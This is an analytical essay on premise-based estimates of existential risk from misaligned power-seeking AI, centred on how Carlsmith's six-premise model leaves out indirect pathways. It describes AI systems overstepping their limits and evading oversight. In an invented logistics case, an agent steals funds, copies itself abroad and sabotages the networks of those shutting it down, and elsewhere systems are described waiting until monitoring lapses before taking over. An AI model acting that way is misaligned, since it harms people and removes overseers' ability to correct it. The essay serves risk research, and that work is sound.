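# Counting indirect catastrophe pathways in premise-based estimates of AI existential risk

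## The six-premise estimate and the cases it leaves out

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential or permanently and drastically reduces it. Extinction is the plainest case. Ord (2020) adds two more in *The precipice*: an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. Philosophers disagree about the exact wording. Greaves compares several definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and notes that people who study these risks worry at least as much about other outcomes that would be about as bad as extinction.

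AI could cause such a catastrophe in several ways. The one at issue here is misaligned power-seeking, in which a problem with an AI system's objectives leads it to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend. To estimate this risk, some researchers split it into premises, guess how likely each one is if the earlier ones hold, and multiply the probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith made a well-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

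Carlsmith's premises lead to one outcome, in which AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. But people could stop the AI systems only after the damage is bad enough to make other catastrophes more likely, such as a great war, the collapse of the institutions that keep modern life going, or the lock-in of a political order that later generations can't undo. It isn't obvious whether a premise-based estimate should count such cases, or where.

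### What counts as power-seeking, and by which systems

Most AI failures fall outside the argument because Carlsmith uses "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that comes from a system's objectives. A trading program that tries to make money but loses it on a bad forecast is incompetent rather than misaligned.

Misaligned behaviour doesn't have to involve seeking power either. His example is a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but during certain storms it sends electricity only to A. People in B may suffer badly, but the system isn't trying to get hold of anything new and doesn't resist when engineers step in. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its planning, or fought attempts to take the grid away from it.

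Money, computing power, infrastructure and influence help with almost any objective, so a system that plans well and has a bad objective will usually have a reason to seek them. Carlsmith calls this hypothesis instrumental convergence. He is sympathetic to it, but he also lists it among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning, strategically aware:

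- An *advanced* system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- A *planning* system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works.
- A *strategically aware* system has a model good enough to represent, fairly accurately, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and things.

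AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans in this sense, but it isn't strategically aware because its model of the world covers only the board. An APS system doesn't have to be superintelligent or match humans at everything. Carlsmith deliberately kept the requirements low, and says they may include systems that pose little threat even in combination.

### The six premises and their product

In plain words, with his 2021 probabilities, the argument says that by 2070:

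1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways once in use than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, together causing more than about $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars (65%).
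5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, to the point of "permanently disempowering ~all of humanity" (40%).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Every figure after the first is conditional on the premises before it. The 65% on premise 4, for instance, is the chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 if there are already affordable APS systems, strong reasons to build them, and a serious alignment problem. Multiplying down the list gives the unconditional chance. Premises 1 and 2 together come to 52%, the third brings that to 20.8%, the fourth to 13.5%, the fifth to 5.4%, and the sixth to 5.1%, which Carlsmith reports as about 5%.

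Using low-end and high-end values for the premises, Carlsmith got totals ranging from about 1% to about 40%, and his central guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations on his mind. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to above 10%. In a shorter version of the report, published in 2023, he gave the same "greater than 10%" probability of seeing humanity permanently disempowered within his lifetime. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building destroys the entire future of the human species. That claim is broader and has no 2070 deadline, so it doesn't fit neatly into the original list.

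The 2022 note replaces the 5% estimate with a new total but doesn't break it down by premise. The 2021 figures remain useful because they give a separate probability for each premise, which readers need in order to see what happens in the scenarios where a premise fails.

### Where the other 95% goes

Carlsmith multiplies the premises' probabilities and takes the calculation no further. He did not publish the shares below, but they follow arithmetically from his figures. Each row gives the probability that a particular premise is the first to fail.

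| Outcome by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Premise 1 fails: APS systems aren't feasible | 35.0% |
| Premise 2 fails: incentives to build them are weak | 13.0% |
| Premise 3 fails: alignment isn't much harder | 31.2% |
| Premise 4 fails: misaligned power-seeking does less than $1 trillion of damage, or never happens | 7.3% |
| Premise 5 fails: it does more than $1 trillion of damage but does not permanently disempower humanity | 8.1% |
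| Premise 6 fails: it disempowers humanity, but this is no existential catastrophe | 0.3% |
| All six hold | 5.1% |

The row for premise 5 is the contained branch of the probability tree. Its probability is 8.1%, which is the 13.5% for the first four premises times the 60% chance that the fifth is false. In these worlds there is at least one contained episode, meaning high-impact misaligned power-seeking that does great damage without leading to permanent disempowerment. The branch is more than one and a half times as likely as the direct pathway, where the power-seeking itself disempowers almost everyone, which has a probability of 5.1%. But the branch adds nothing to the estimate, because the estimate counts only worlds where every premise is true.

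That zero comes from how the sum is constructed, so it doesn't imply that Carlsmith believes these worlds are safe. But the 5% excludes any indirect pathway, in which a contained episode leads to an existential catastrophe through war, collapse or lock-in.

The size of the branch isn't a measure of risk, either. Most of the 8.1% might turn out fine. Some of it may consist of worlds where AI systems directly disempower humanity after 2070, the cutoff date in every premise. The branch also counts each world once, even one with five trillion-dollar incidents. It excludes worlds where several contained episodes come before a successful takeover, because those belong to the direct pathway.

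The size of the contained branch depends heavily on premise 5. With the other figures fixed, the branch is more likely than the direct pathway whenever premise 5 is below about 51%. Someone who thinks trillion-dollar failures almost always end in takeover, and puts premise 5 at 95%, gets a contained branch of only 0.7%. For the same reason, a reader who knows only that Carlsmith became more worried in 2022 can't say whether these cases matter more or less on his later view. Suppose the total doubled to a little over 10%. If the whole increase came from premises 1 to 4, the contained branch also doubled, to about 16%. If it all came from premise 5, which would have to rise to 80%, the branch shrank to 2.7%.

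Carlsmith describes his six-premise estimate as a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking, and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't strictly fit the premises. His examples are systems that people deploy by accident, systems they build out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, and power-seeking by systems that fall short of the APS definition. In each example, AI causes a catastrophe even though a premise before premise 5 fails, but none involves premise 5 itself failing.

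Other versions of the argument hide the contained branch altogether. An appendix to the same report has a three-premise version: APS systems become feasible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive (35%), and misaligned systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. But the worlds that fail at the last step now come to 18.2%, and that figure combines everything from no trouble to near-ruin. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, condenses the argument to four steps: capable systems, misaligned goals, power-seeking, and human disempowerment that constitutes an existential catastrophe. This version also has no separate step for serious damage short of disempowerment. The missing cases are visible in the six-premise version because it has a trillion-dollar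 threshold just before the disempowerment step.

### What happens in the contained branch

The premise 4 threshold is a trillion dollars of damage. For comparison, Carlsmith gives costs of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, about $770 billion for the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone. The contained branch therefore covers everything from roughly six times Katrina's cost up to, but not including, permanent disempowerment. An episode as costly as the pandemic was to the United States would cause about sixteen times the threshold damage, and premise 5 could still be false.

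His own picture of these worlds is mixed. In the hopeful version, deployed systems fail in increasingly severe ways, such as stealing money, seizing control of infrastructure and manipulating people on a large scale, but people contain and correct each failure. Bad incidents also lead companies to recall products, legislatures to pass laws and governments to reach agreements, perhaps even global bans that would have seemed out of the question before. He gives the example of nuclear power, which countries such as the US cut back after high-profile accidents, possibly too much.

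Correction can also fall short. If AI capabilities rise very fast, there is little time to learn from one failure before the next. If safe methods cost more or work less well, cautious developers fall behind reckless ones. Patches may fix a system's visible behavior without changing its objectives. Even if people contain one episode, it could make a second possible. A misaligned system may behave well for years because open power-seeking isn't worth the risk of getting caught, then change course when *other* misaligned systems have disrupted civilization enough to improve its odds.

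Carlsmith also considers cases, mostly with many AI systems, where humans don't get the power back because they can't remove a misaligned system or won't accept the consequences of removing it. They might compromise with it or confine it to some limited domain, and end up sharing power without losing it entirely. A footnote gives two examples of why removal might be so damaging. A system might have made so many copies of itself that getting rid of them would take an extreme technological "reset", such as shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. Or it might control weapons powerful enough to make continued conflict extremely destructive.

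This case belongs to the "contained" branch only because humanity has not permanently lost nearly all its power, the only outcome premise 5 covers. Carlsmith thinks that a world at this point has "likely become quite dire" and doubts that the arrangement would last, since a system with long-term goals would still have reasons and opportunities to gain more power. He mentions the reset and the destructive conflict to explain why people might choose to share power. He doesn't consider what either would do to civilization if people chose it instead, and the estimate has no term for those effects.

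### An invented case

Suppose a logistics company gives an AI agent the job of keeping goods moving as cheaply as possible. The agent works out that it could do the job better with more money and computing power than the company allows. It drains funds from customers' accounts, rents servers under false names and copies itself onto machines in a dozen countries. When network operators start cutting it off, it disrupts their networks to slow the operators down. Payment systems and several ports stop working.

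One of the affected countries has nuclear weapons, and so does its hostile neighbour. The country's officials see missing money, hijacked servers and ports that have stopped working, and conclude that the neighbour has begun an attack. They mobilize, and the neighbour, which has done nothing, mobilizes in response. After five weeks, engineers trace the last copies of the agent and shut them down. The damage comes to $2 trillion. No AI system holds any power that it shouldn't, but both countries have their forces on alert.

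In Carlsmith's scheme, premises 1 to 4 are true of this world. If nothing worse happens before 2070, premise 5 is false, so premise 6 does not apply and the case adds nothing to the total.

Suppose instead that a week after the shutdown, with both sides still on alert, a commander misreads a radar signal and fires, starting a nuclear war from which the survivors never rebuild. By Ord's definition this unrecoverable collapse is an existential catastrophe. On the more natural reading, though, premise 5 is still false and the score is still zero, because Carlsmith describes his worry as humanity "permanently disempowered by AI systems we've lost control over", and here the AI system was off before the first missile was launched. One could argue instead that premise 5 is true, since the power-seeking set off the war and the premise covers power-seeking that scales "in aggregate".

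A less damaging version of the episode would fail at an earlier premise. Suppose the engineers need only one week and the damage stops at $300 billion, about twice the damage from Hurricane Katrina. If that is the worst misaligned power-seeking before 2070, premise 4 is false. Yet the officials have made the same mistake, and the same two armies have mobilized. This case falls in the table's 7.3% row, along with worlds where no deployed AI system ever seeks power.

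## The view that only direct disempowerment should count

On one view, the logistics case should score zero. The estimate is meant to give the probability that AI systems will permanently take power away from humanity, and in this case they don't. Somebody should still estimate the chance of a nuclear war like the one that follows the shutdown, but on this view that chance belongs in a separate estimate of nuclear war risk.

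Carlsmith says little in defence of this view, only that he is looking at "a very specific type of worry" and that there are many others, including other ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. But his report contains much of what a defence would need.

### The case for a narrow estimate

Misaligned power-seeking differs in kind from other dangers, which is probably the best reason for keeping it separate. Carlsmith contrasts it with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but unlike a capable AI system that wants to keep its power, it can't try to spread or plan around the people cleaning it up. His argument is about whether humans would lose a contest with opponents like that, and in the logistics case they win. The following week they face the much older problem of two frightened governments with missiles, and a criminal gang or a bad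 software update could have put them in the same position.

The two problems also call for different work. To stop AI systems from seeking power, engineers have to shape the systems' objectives, limit their capabilities or control the situations they encounter. To stop a war between neighbouring states that fear each other, governments need hotlines, better radar and more time to decide. Carlsmith touched on this in a 2021 online discussion of his draft, when a reader asked whether it mattered if an AI system or a small group of people using one took over the world. He replied that he worried about both, and that one big practical difference is that misalignment makes certain kinds of technical work more relevant.

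I don't think the point about remedies carries over to the war, though.

An agent with the right objectives would not have drained the accounts, so alignment work would have prevented the war too. Leaving the war out of the estimate therefore makes that work look less valuable than it is. Readers may well use the 5% to guide spending, although Carlsmith did not offer it for that purpose and set aside the question of which interventions would lower the risk.

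A narrow estimate also makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Suppose two forecasters accept all six of the 2021 figures but disagree only about nuclear war. One thinks a contained episode raises the chance of existential catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and the other thinks it does so by 10. If both include the war, their totals are about 5.2% and 5.9%, and anyone comparing the totals would think they disagreed about AI. If both leave it out, their totals are the same, 5.1%. But a separate line for the war would show the disagreement just as well, so this is a stronger reason to keep the war out of premise 5 than to leave it uncounted.

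Including indirect pathways can also lead to double counting. People often list existential risks by cause, with one entry for AI, another for nuclear war and perhaps another for misuse, and then add them up. If the same war appears under both AI and nuclear war, the sum is too high. Counting only direct disempowerment under AI prevents this, but it can leave some risks out of the total. For example, a nuclear forecaster who has only ordinary disputes and accidents in mind won't have included a war that began with a runaway logistics agent.

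### What Carlsmith's adjustments cover

Carlsmith calls the percentage point or two he would add to his lower bound "especially unprincipled" and says differences this small are in the noise anyway. His examples of what the extra points might cover include no contained episodes.

He also says the extra points exclude scenarios that don't "center on" misaligned power-seeking, such as AI systems empowering human actors in the wrong ways or misaligned systems causing a catastrophe without seeking power. The logistics agent fits neither description, since it was misaligned and did seek power.

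The 2021 discussion helps explain why Carlsmith didn't consider such cases. He wrote that premises 4 to 6 are "implied by basically any" scenario in which power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe before 2070. If a premise were false in such a scenario, he expected it to be premise 2 or 3, and he didn't think these exceptions made up more than about half of the risk. The percentage points he added in the report amount to a smaller share, roughly a sixth to a little over a quarter of the adjusted total.

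His claim is easy to accept if the catastrophe is a takeover. Another reader asked about a world where a careless teenager builds a dangerous system in a basement while everyone else finds alignment easy. Premise 3 is false in that world. But if the teenager's system goes on to disempower humanity, it has almost certainly done a trillion dollars of damage by then, so premises 4 and 5 are still true.

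In the nuclear war case, by contrast, premise 4 is true but premise 5, on the natural reading, is false. If power-seeking AI counts as the cause, the war is a counterexample to Carlsmith's claim. One invented case does little to weaken the claim, because "basically any" allows for exceptions. Refuting it would require showing that wars like this make up a substantial part of the risk.

Carlsmith could also keep the claim by denying that the war centers on power-seeking. He gives no test for this, and his text supports both readings. The two examples he excludes involve no misaligned power-seeking, whereas the agent's thefts and hacking set off this crisis. That suggests the war could belong in the extra percentage point or two. On the other hand, he is worried about AI systems beyond human control, and there is no such system by the time the missiles are launched. In the discussion he referred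 instead to scenarios "driven by" power-seeking, misaligned AI, which is no more precise.

If premise 5 covers any permanent disempowerment that the power-seeking leads to, Carlsmith's 40% for that premise already includes the war. So the war could be counted in the 5%, in the extra points or in neither, and nothing he wrote in 2021 settles which.

Carlsmith does say that he would feel a lot less worried if he learned that one or more premises were false. That makes sense for premise 1, because a world without APS systems has nothing to contain. It is less obvious for premise 5 when the first four are true. Carlsmith thinks worlds struggling with serious alignment failures needn't end in existential catastrophe if people can correct the problem and keep it from coming back. The engineers in the logistics case do both, and the war starts anyway. His condition doesn't cover the state the world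 is in after people solve the AI problem.

### Whether the scope has changed since 2021

Carlsmith's more recent work excludes the war more firmly. *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the introduction to his 2025 essay series, describes a future in which humans permanently and involuntarily lose control of civilization and superintelligent AI agents become the dominant actors.

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the first essay in the series, turns this into a definition. He says that an AI system has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. A "loss of control" is the extreme case, in which people fail to correct this behaviour and rogue systems come to dominate the world, leaving humans dead or on the margins. If rogue AIs end up with only a fraction of civilization, he doesn't count it as a full loss of control,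 though he thinks his discussion of how to prevent rogue behaviour still applies. He is concerned with the distinction between rogue AI power and anything else.

A ruined planet with no working AI on it falls under "anything else". Carlsmith defines safety as avoiding a loss of control, and failure on the alignment problem as failure on safety. By these definitions, the people in the logistics case have not failed on the alignment problem, even though their civilization is gone. He wouldn't call that a good outcome. He notes that even a "victory" on alignment can be bad overall, and that his restricted sense of "safety" leaves out misuse, for instance.

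Carlsmith presents loss of control as the same sort of scenario he described in 2021, but at least one case fits the 2021 wording and not the 2025 wording. Suppose the logistics agent starts the nuclear war on purpose, hoping that the confusion will keep engineers away from its servers, and the war destroys the servers along with everything else. The agent's power-seeking has permanently disempowered humanity, which is all that premise 5 requires. The 2021 report also lists nuclear weapons and sowing conflict and mistrust among the means a power-seeking system might use. But the 2025 definition requires rogue AIs to end up dominant, and the war has destroyed this one. Either Carlsmith has narrowed the scope slightly or his older wording was looser than he intended.

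The 2025 essay has no 2070 deadline, trillion-dollar threshold or probabilities, so it doesn't show whether Carlsmith would now put the original war in his extra percentage points. His *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, published as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), is an earlier condensed form of the 2021 report. A *Summary* of it describes the familiar danger of AI systems collectively disempowering humanity.

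In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three things "disempowering" could mean. Domination occurs when AI systems have illegitimate power over people, incapacitation when people lose the capacity to feed and house themselves and build good lives, and disenfranchisement when humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilization. One can happen without another. If AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy and left people to flourish on Earth, humanity would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. The survivors of the nuclear war are incapacitated, though no AI system dominates them.

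These distinctions weaken the claim that a narrow estimate gives forecasters one clear question to answer. Two forecasters could both leave out the war and still answer premise 5 differently because one is thinking of incapacitation and the other of disenfranchisement.

Bales is interested in takeover, but his wording varies too. His abstract describes AI systems seizing power "in a way that leads to human disempowerment", while his introduction describes them disempowering humanity "in doing so". The logistics agent's seizure of money and servers did lead to the war, so it might meet the abstract's looser description. But the seizure itself disempowered nobody permanently, so it fails the introduction's stricter one. Bales also names two routes to disempowerment that he leaves for others to study: a small group of people using AI to seize power, and AI making the world too complex for humans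 to steer. He doesn't mention a war that follows a contained episode.

### The objection from narrow categories

In the 2021 discussion, one reader worried that defining a risk narrowly could make people feel safer than they should. Moving some catastrophes from "misaligned AI" to "AI in general" lowers the first estimate without making the world less dangerous, and some people may see only that estimate. The reader asked Carlsmith to give his estimates for all AI-related existential risk and for existential risk from every source. These would help people choose which risks to work on. They would also make forecasters easier to compare, since some are more pessimistic than others about everything, and this affects the relative sizes of a person's estimates less than the absolute sizes.

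A risk like the nuclear war can go uncounted because the AI forecaster leaves it to the nuclear forecaster, who may never have thought of it. Carlsmith's descriptions of his estimate make this easier. At the start of the report, he gives about 5% as the chance of existential catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises are true. After multiplying the premises, he calls this figure the probability of existential catastrophe "from misaligned, power-seeking AI". The two descriptions are nearly equivalent if takeover is the only route that matters. But if contained episodes often lead to war, the second description covers much more risk than the figure includes.

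A defender of the narrow estimate can reply that authors should publish it beside a total. The reader who raised the objection had asked for little more than that, and thought narrow categories would mislead less if authors also gave more general figures. The narrow figure would still estimate the risk from direct disempowerment, and the difference between it and the total would show how much risk came from other pathways.

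Carlsmith's 2021 report has no such total. Subtracting its estimate from his broader, double-digit estimate of 2025 wouldn't give a useful number, because only the 2021 estimate has a deadline. Even if the dates matched, the difference would combine wars that follow contained episodes with misuse and every other way that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Readers interested in the contained episodes would still need a separate estimate.

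## The view that contained episodes need their own branch

A forecaster who wants to count both takeovers and wars like the one in the logistics case can keep Carlsmith's premises and add a branch for cases where premise 5 fails. On this view, his 5% is acceptable for the pathway it covers, but it is a mistake to assume that a contained episode cannot still lead to catastrophe.

Nuclear engineers have a standard diagram for this, the event tree. As the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it in *Event tree*, the diagram starts with an event that challenges a plant and branches according to whether each safety system works. Every sequence ends in either safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. The first large-scale use of event trees was the regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on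 a workshop with 22 experts.

Carlsmith's six premises also form a tree, but only the "yes" side of each fork continues. This looks odd at premise 5, where the "no" side includes worlds in which people have stopped the AI systems after more than a trillion dollars of damage. In some of those worlds two armies are still on alert, so it would be rash to count every "no" as a safe recovery.

### Building the branch

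Let A be the probability that premises 1 to 4 are all true, d the probability of premise 5 given those four, and c the probability of premise 6 given the first five. Carlsmith's 2021 figures make A 13.5%, d 40% and c 95%. Then let q be the excess probability, which is the chance of existential catastrophe after a contained episode minus the chance if the episode had not happened. The risk from power-seeking is

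A[dc + (1 − d)q]

Only the A × d × c part of this formula is Carlsmith's. It is the probability that every premise holds, 5.1%. The contained branch, A × (1 − d), has a probability of 8.1%, and multiplying that by q gives the existential risk that contained episodes add. If q is zero, the formula gives Carlsmith's total, and each percentage point of q adds about 0.08 percentage points to it.

The formula fixes only one gap. Worlds that fail at premise 4 or earlier still add nothing, so the $300 billion version of the logistics case still scores zero. The few worlds where AI systems disempower humanity but this is not a catastrophe also add nothing.

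Premise 5 can't be both true and false in the same world, so no war sits on both sides of the fork and a forecaster can simply add the two halves. This also takes some of the heat out of the argument about what premise 5 means. Someone who thinks it covers a war that the episode sets off puts that war into d, and someone who thinks it doesn't puts the war into q. Trouble starts only if the same person uses one reading for d and the other for q. (The tree can't stop anyone from counting the war again in a separate estimate of nuclear risk.)

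There is no such protection inside q. A nuclear war can cause a collapse, and a dictator can then lock in control over whatever is left. Someone who guesses 2 points for war, 2 for collapse and 1 for lock-in needs to check that no catastrophe is counted under two of these headings before entering 5 in the formula.

The value of q also has to be an average over the worlds where the episode is contained, not over all the worlds that pass premise 4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the worlds that pass premise 4 are sturdy and half are fragile. In sturdy worlds, a takeover follows 10% of the time, and a contained episode adds 1 percentage point of existential risk. In fragile worlds, the figures are 70% and 9 points. The average of d is then 40%, so 60% of episodes are contained, and most of those happen in sturdy worlds. Contained episodes add 0.45 points of risk through sturdy worlds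 and 1.35 through fragile ones, for a total of 1.8 points, which makes the correct q 3 points. Using the plain average of q across both kinds of world, 5 points, would overstate the total as 3 points.

In that example, a forecaster who asks how dangerous a trillion-dollar AI disaster would be, but forgets that people contained this one, would set q too high. The same mistake could also make q too low. If people tend to contain AI systems by drastic means, such as destroying all existing computers, which Carlsmith mentions, then the worlds where they succeed may be in unusually bad shape.

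### Why q is a difference between two worlds

The estimate should count only the existential risk that a contained episode adds. Using the whole chance of existential catastrophe after the episode would be simpler, but it would blame AI for every later nuclear war. The two neighbours in the logistics case had been enemies for years before anyone built the agent. If the chance of a war that ends civilization was 4% without the agent and 6% with it, the agent is responsible for 2 percentage points.

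The formula makes no matching subtraction for the direct pathway, although in some of the worlds where AI systems take over, humanity would presumably have ruined itself anyway. The formula therefore adds a probability to a change in probability. This is a little untidy, but it leaves Carlsmith's figure unchanged.

A difference has to be measured against a baseline, and there are several candidates. A world with no advanced AI is a poor one, because q would then include everything else that AI does to the risk of war, from better missiles to mass unemployment. A world in which all AI systems are aligned is more attractive, because the comparison would show how much harm misalignment does overall, which a funder of alignment research might well want to know. But it would also attribute to the episode harm that misaligned systems do in smaller ways, without any high-impact power-seeking.

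To isolate the episode's effect, we need to compare it with a world that has the same misaligned systems, but where none of them seeks power in a high-impact way before 2070. This world is strange to picture because the systems still have bad objectives, though perhaps they never meet an opportunity worth taking.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, make a similar subtraction. They estimate the "baseline" risk of, for example, a cyberattack by people who make little or no use of AI, and then work out how much language models add. They say this applies somewhat differently to loss of control, where there is no baseline. That is true of an AI takeover, which can't happen without AI, but the war in the logistics case does have a baseline, because governments could start a nuclear war without AI.

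The difference may not be positive. Governments that have just come close to war over a runaway logistics program might install a hotline or take their missiles off alert. New limits on AI agents might also hinder a terrorist who wanted to use one to help make a pathogen. In the comparison world the episode never happens, so nobody takes these precautions. If they prevent more catastrophes than the episode causes, q is negative and the contained branch lowers the total.

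### The later-takeover trap

Suppose engineers contain the logistics agent in 2045, but the damage leaves governments poor and distracted, and they stop paying for AI monitoring. In 2055 a different system, which has behaved well until then, detects that nobody is monitoring it and takes over permanently. The 2045 episode clearly contributed to the takeover, so it seems natural to include some of this risk in q.

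That would count this world twice. Premise 5 requires only that some of the power-seeking scale "(in aggregate)" to permanent disempowerment by 2070, not that the first system win. This world meets that condition, so it was never in the contained branch, and its probability is already part of d. Carlsmith describes misaligned systems that wait until others have disrupted civilization, so his 40% presumably allows for them.

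Suppose the first four premises hold in 100 worlds. AI systems take over by 2070 in 40 of them, and in 10 of those 40, an earlier episode that was contained at the time helped bring about the takeover. The other 60 worlds make up the contained branch. A forecaster who has the 10 in mind when choosing q counts them twice and ends up with 50 takeovers instead of 40. This adds almost 17 percentage points to q and raises Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to about 6.5%.

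Anyone who finds this story convincing and thinks the usual estimates neglect it should raise the probability of premise 5 instead. Raising d from 40% to 45% increases the direct pathway's probability to 5.8% and lowers the contained branch's to 7.4%.

The same applies to the benefits of a contained episode. If the scare in 2045 leads to a ban on the kind of system that would have taken over in 2055, the ban lowers d. Preventing that takeover can't also make q negative, because the comparison world has no takeover before 2070 either. Much of the benefit that people hope for from warning shots therefore belongs in premise 5. Only their effect on other catastrophes, such as wars between states, belongs in q.

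Takeovers after 2070 are harder to classify. If the agent's rampage comes in 2065 and the takeover in 2075, premise 5 is false because the takeover misses the 2070 deadline. A forecaster can apply the deadline to everything and leave the case out, or extend q past 2070 to include any extra risk. Either is defensible, but in the second case the total is no longer a probability "by 2070". For a war, it seems sensible to use the start date, because nobody could confirm by the deadline that the survivors of a war in 2069 will never rebuild.

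A human takeover is easier to classify. If a general uses the emergency to set up a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove, people still hold the power, so premise 5 is false. The extra risk of that lock-in counts toward q.

### Rewording the premises instead

One might try to avoid this bookkeeping by changing premise 5 to say that the power-seeking "causes existential catastrophe", dropping premise 6, and multiplying five numbers instead of six. The reworded premise clearly covers the nuclear war, along with any collapse or lock-in that an episode causes.

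But the answer doesn't show how much of the probability comes from takeover and how much from everything else. A forecaster who gives 45% might believe that AI systems nearly always win, or that they usually lose and leave a ruined world behind. A forecaster thinking only of takeover might also give the same figure as before, and nobody could tell from the answer that they had left out the war.

The reworded premise and the formula also differ in how they treat catastrophes that the episodes prevent. Suppose that in the 60 contained worlds the episodes cause three wars that end civilization, and the precautions people take afterwards prevent two others. The reworded premise counts three catastrophes, while the formula counts one, because q measures the net change. The gross count is useful for assigning blame, but estimating how much more dangerous the episodes make the world requires the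 net figure. The reworded premise can never give a negative answer, so it cannot show that an episode did more good than harm.

Carlsmith's own shorter version ends with misaligned systems disempowering humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". He wrote it partly to guard against a bias in longer lists of premises, which tend to produce lower totals because people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability.

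The shorter version covers some cases that the original excludes. It has no trillion-dollar threshold and doesn't require strong incentives to build the systems. It also drops the words "permanently" and "all of humanity", so a takeover of half the world would count if it were bad enough. But the AI systems must still do the disempowering. On the natural reading, that excludes the case at issue, in which a war starts a week after engineers have shut down the last of the systems.

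The shorter version also combines the chance of disempowerment and how bad it would be into a single estimate of 20%. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses Bales's three senses of "disempowerment" and his argument that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe. In the six-premise version, a forecaster with one of the milder senses in mind can lower c and leave d unchanged.

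### What existing models do

An interactive version of Carlsmith's estimate, built in the modelling program Analytica, lets users set the six probabilities and compare their answers with those of reviewers whom Open Philanthropy consulted. The model also turns single figures into ranges and gives weight to broader considerations, such as how accurate past predictions of catastrophe have been.

Despite these additions, the model still calculates the catastrophe figure from the premises by multiplying their probabilities. It displays the chance of reaching each stage, so a user can find the probability of the contained branch by subtracting the result for premise 5 from the result for premise 4, but the model does nothing further with that branch. The broader considerations concern AI catastrophe in general, so they may include some indirect risk, though a user couldn't say how much.

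Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, come closer to a separate branch. They consider three permanent endpoints, namely extinction, irreversible collapse and the permanent loss of meaningful human influence. They then divide the worlds that reach one of these endpoints according to whether a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI occurs:

existential risk = p_cat(1 − Q_cat) + P(endpoint without catastrophe)

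Here p_cat is the probability of such a catastrophe, and Q_cat is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints if it happens. The last term covers cases like gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take any back. The two terms can't overlap, and the authors deliberately put no numbers on them.

This resembles the branch formula but divides the outcomes differently. A violent AI takeover and a nuclear war after a contained episode can both fall under the first term, while a bloodless takeover falls under the second. "Involving AI" also covers misuse and reckless competition between companies, so p_cat is much broader than A.

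1 − Q_cat also differs from q because it is the whole chance of a permanent endpoint after the catastrophe, without subtracting the chance that one would have occurred anyway. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that it isn't enough for a catastrophe and an endpoint to occur together, and that one needs an account of how the catastrophe contributed to the endpoint, but their equation doesn't include one.

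They do point out that an intervention can lower Q_cat and still make the world safer, if the catastrophes it prevents are mostly recoverable. Suppose p_cat is 10% and Q_cat is 90%, for a risk of 1%. A new safeguard then stops most of the milder catastrophes, so p_cat falls to 4% and Q_cat to 80%. The risk is now 0.8%, although any catastrophe that does occur is twice as likely to be permanent. Better AI safety could likewise raise q by leaving only the worst episodes, and anyone who watched q alone would think things were getting worse.

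Engineers who adapt techniques from the nuclear industry to AI have so far offered more method than numbers on the missing branch. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, traces pathways from an AI system's characteristics to harm in society and sorts the risks into broad bands. Its suggested formula for likelihood is designed for misuse and again follows a single path through the tree. As Murray and colleagues report it, the formula multiplies the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that harm follows.

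*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a different technique, which treats accidents as failures of control. It lists ways a safeguard can fail, such as when a rule is missing because AI development has outpaced regulation. This helps explain how an episode begins, but the contained branch needs an account of what happens after people regain control.

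Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control eventually, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. It is an awkward fit here for two reasons. They avoid steps whose outcomes lead down different paths, and premise 5 becomes such a step once both of its answers can end in catastrophe. They also don't claim that the method works for diffuse risks that depend on effects cascading over time. A modeller could avoid the first problem by treating the war as a separate scenario, but the second is harder to avoid because an indirect pathway is a cascade almost by definition.

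Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on whether event trees or some other structure suit AI risk best. Their workshop also suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound, because they model just a few of a vast number of scenarios. That supports adding the contained branch. But participants doubted that more detailed models are worth having when the data are so poor, since extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. The data are especially poor for loss of control, which has no historical examples.

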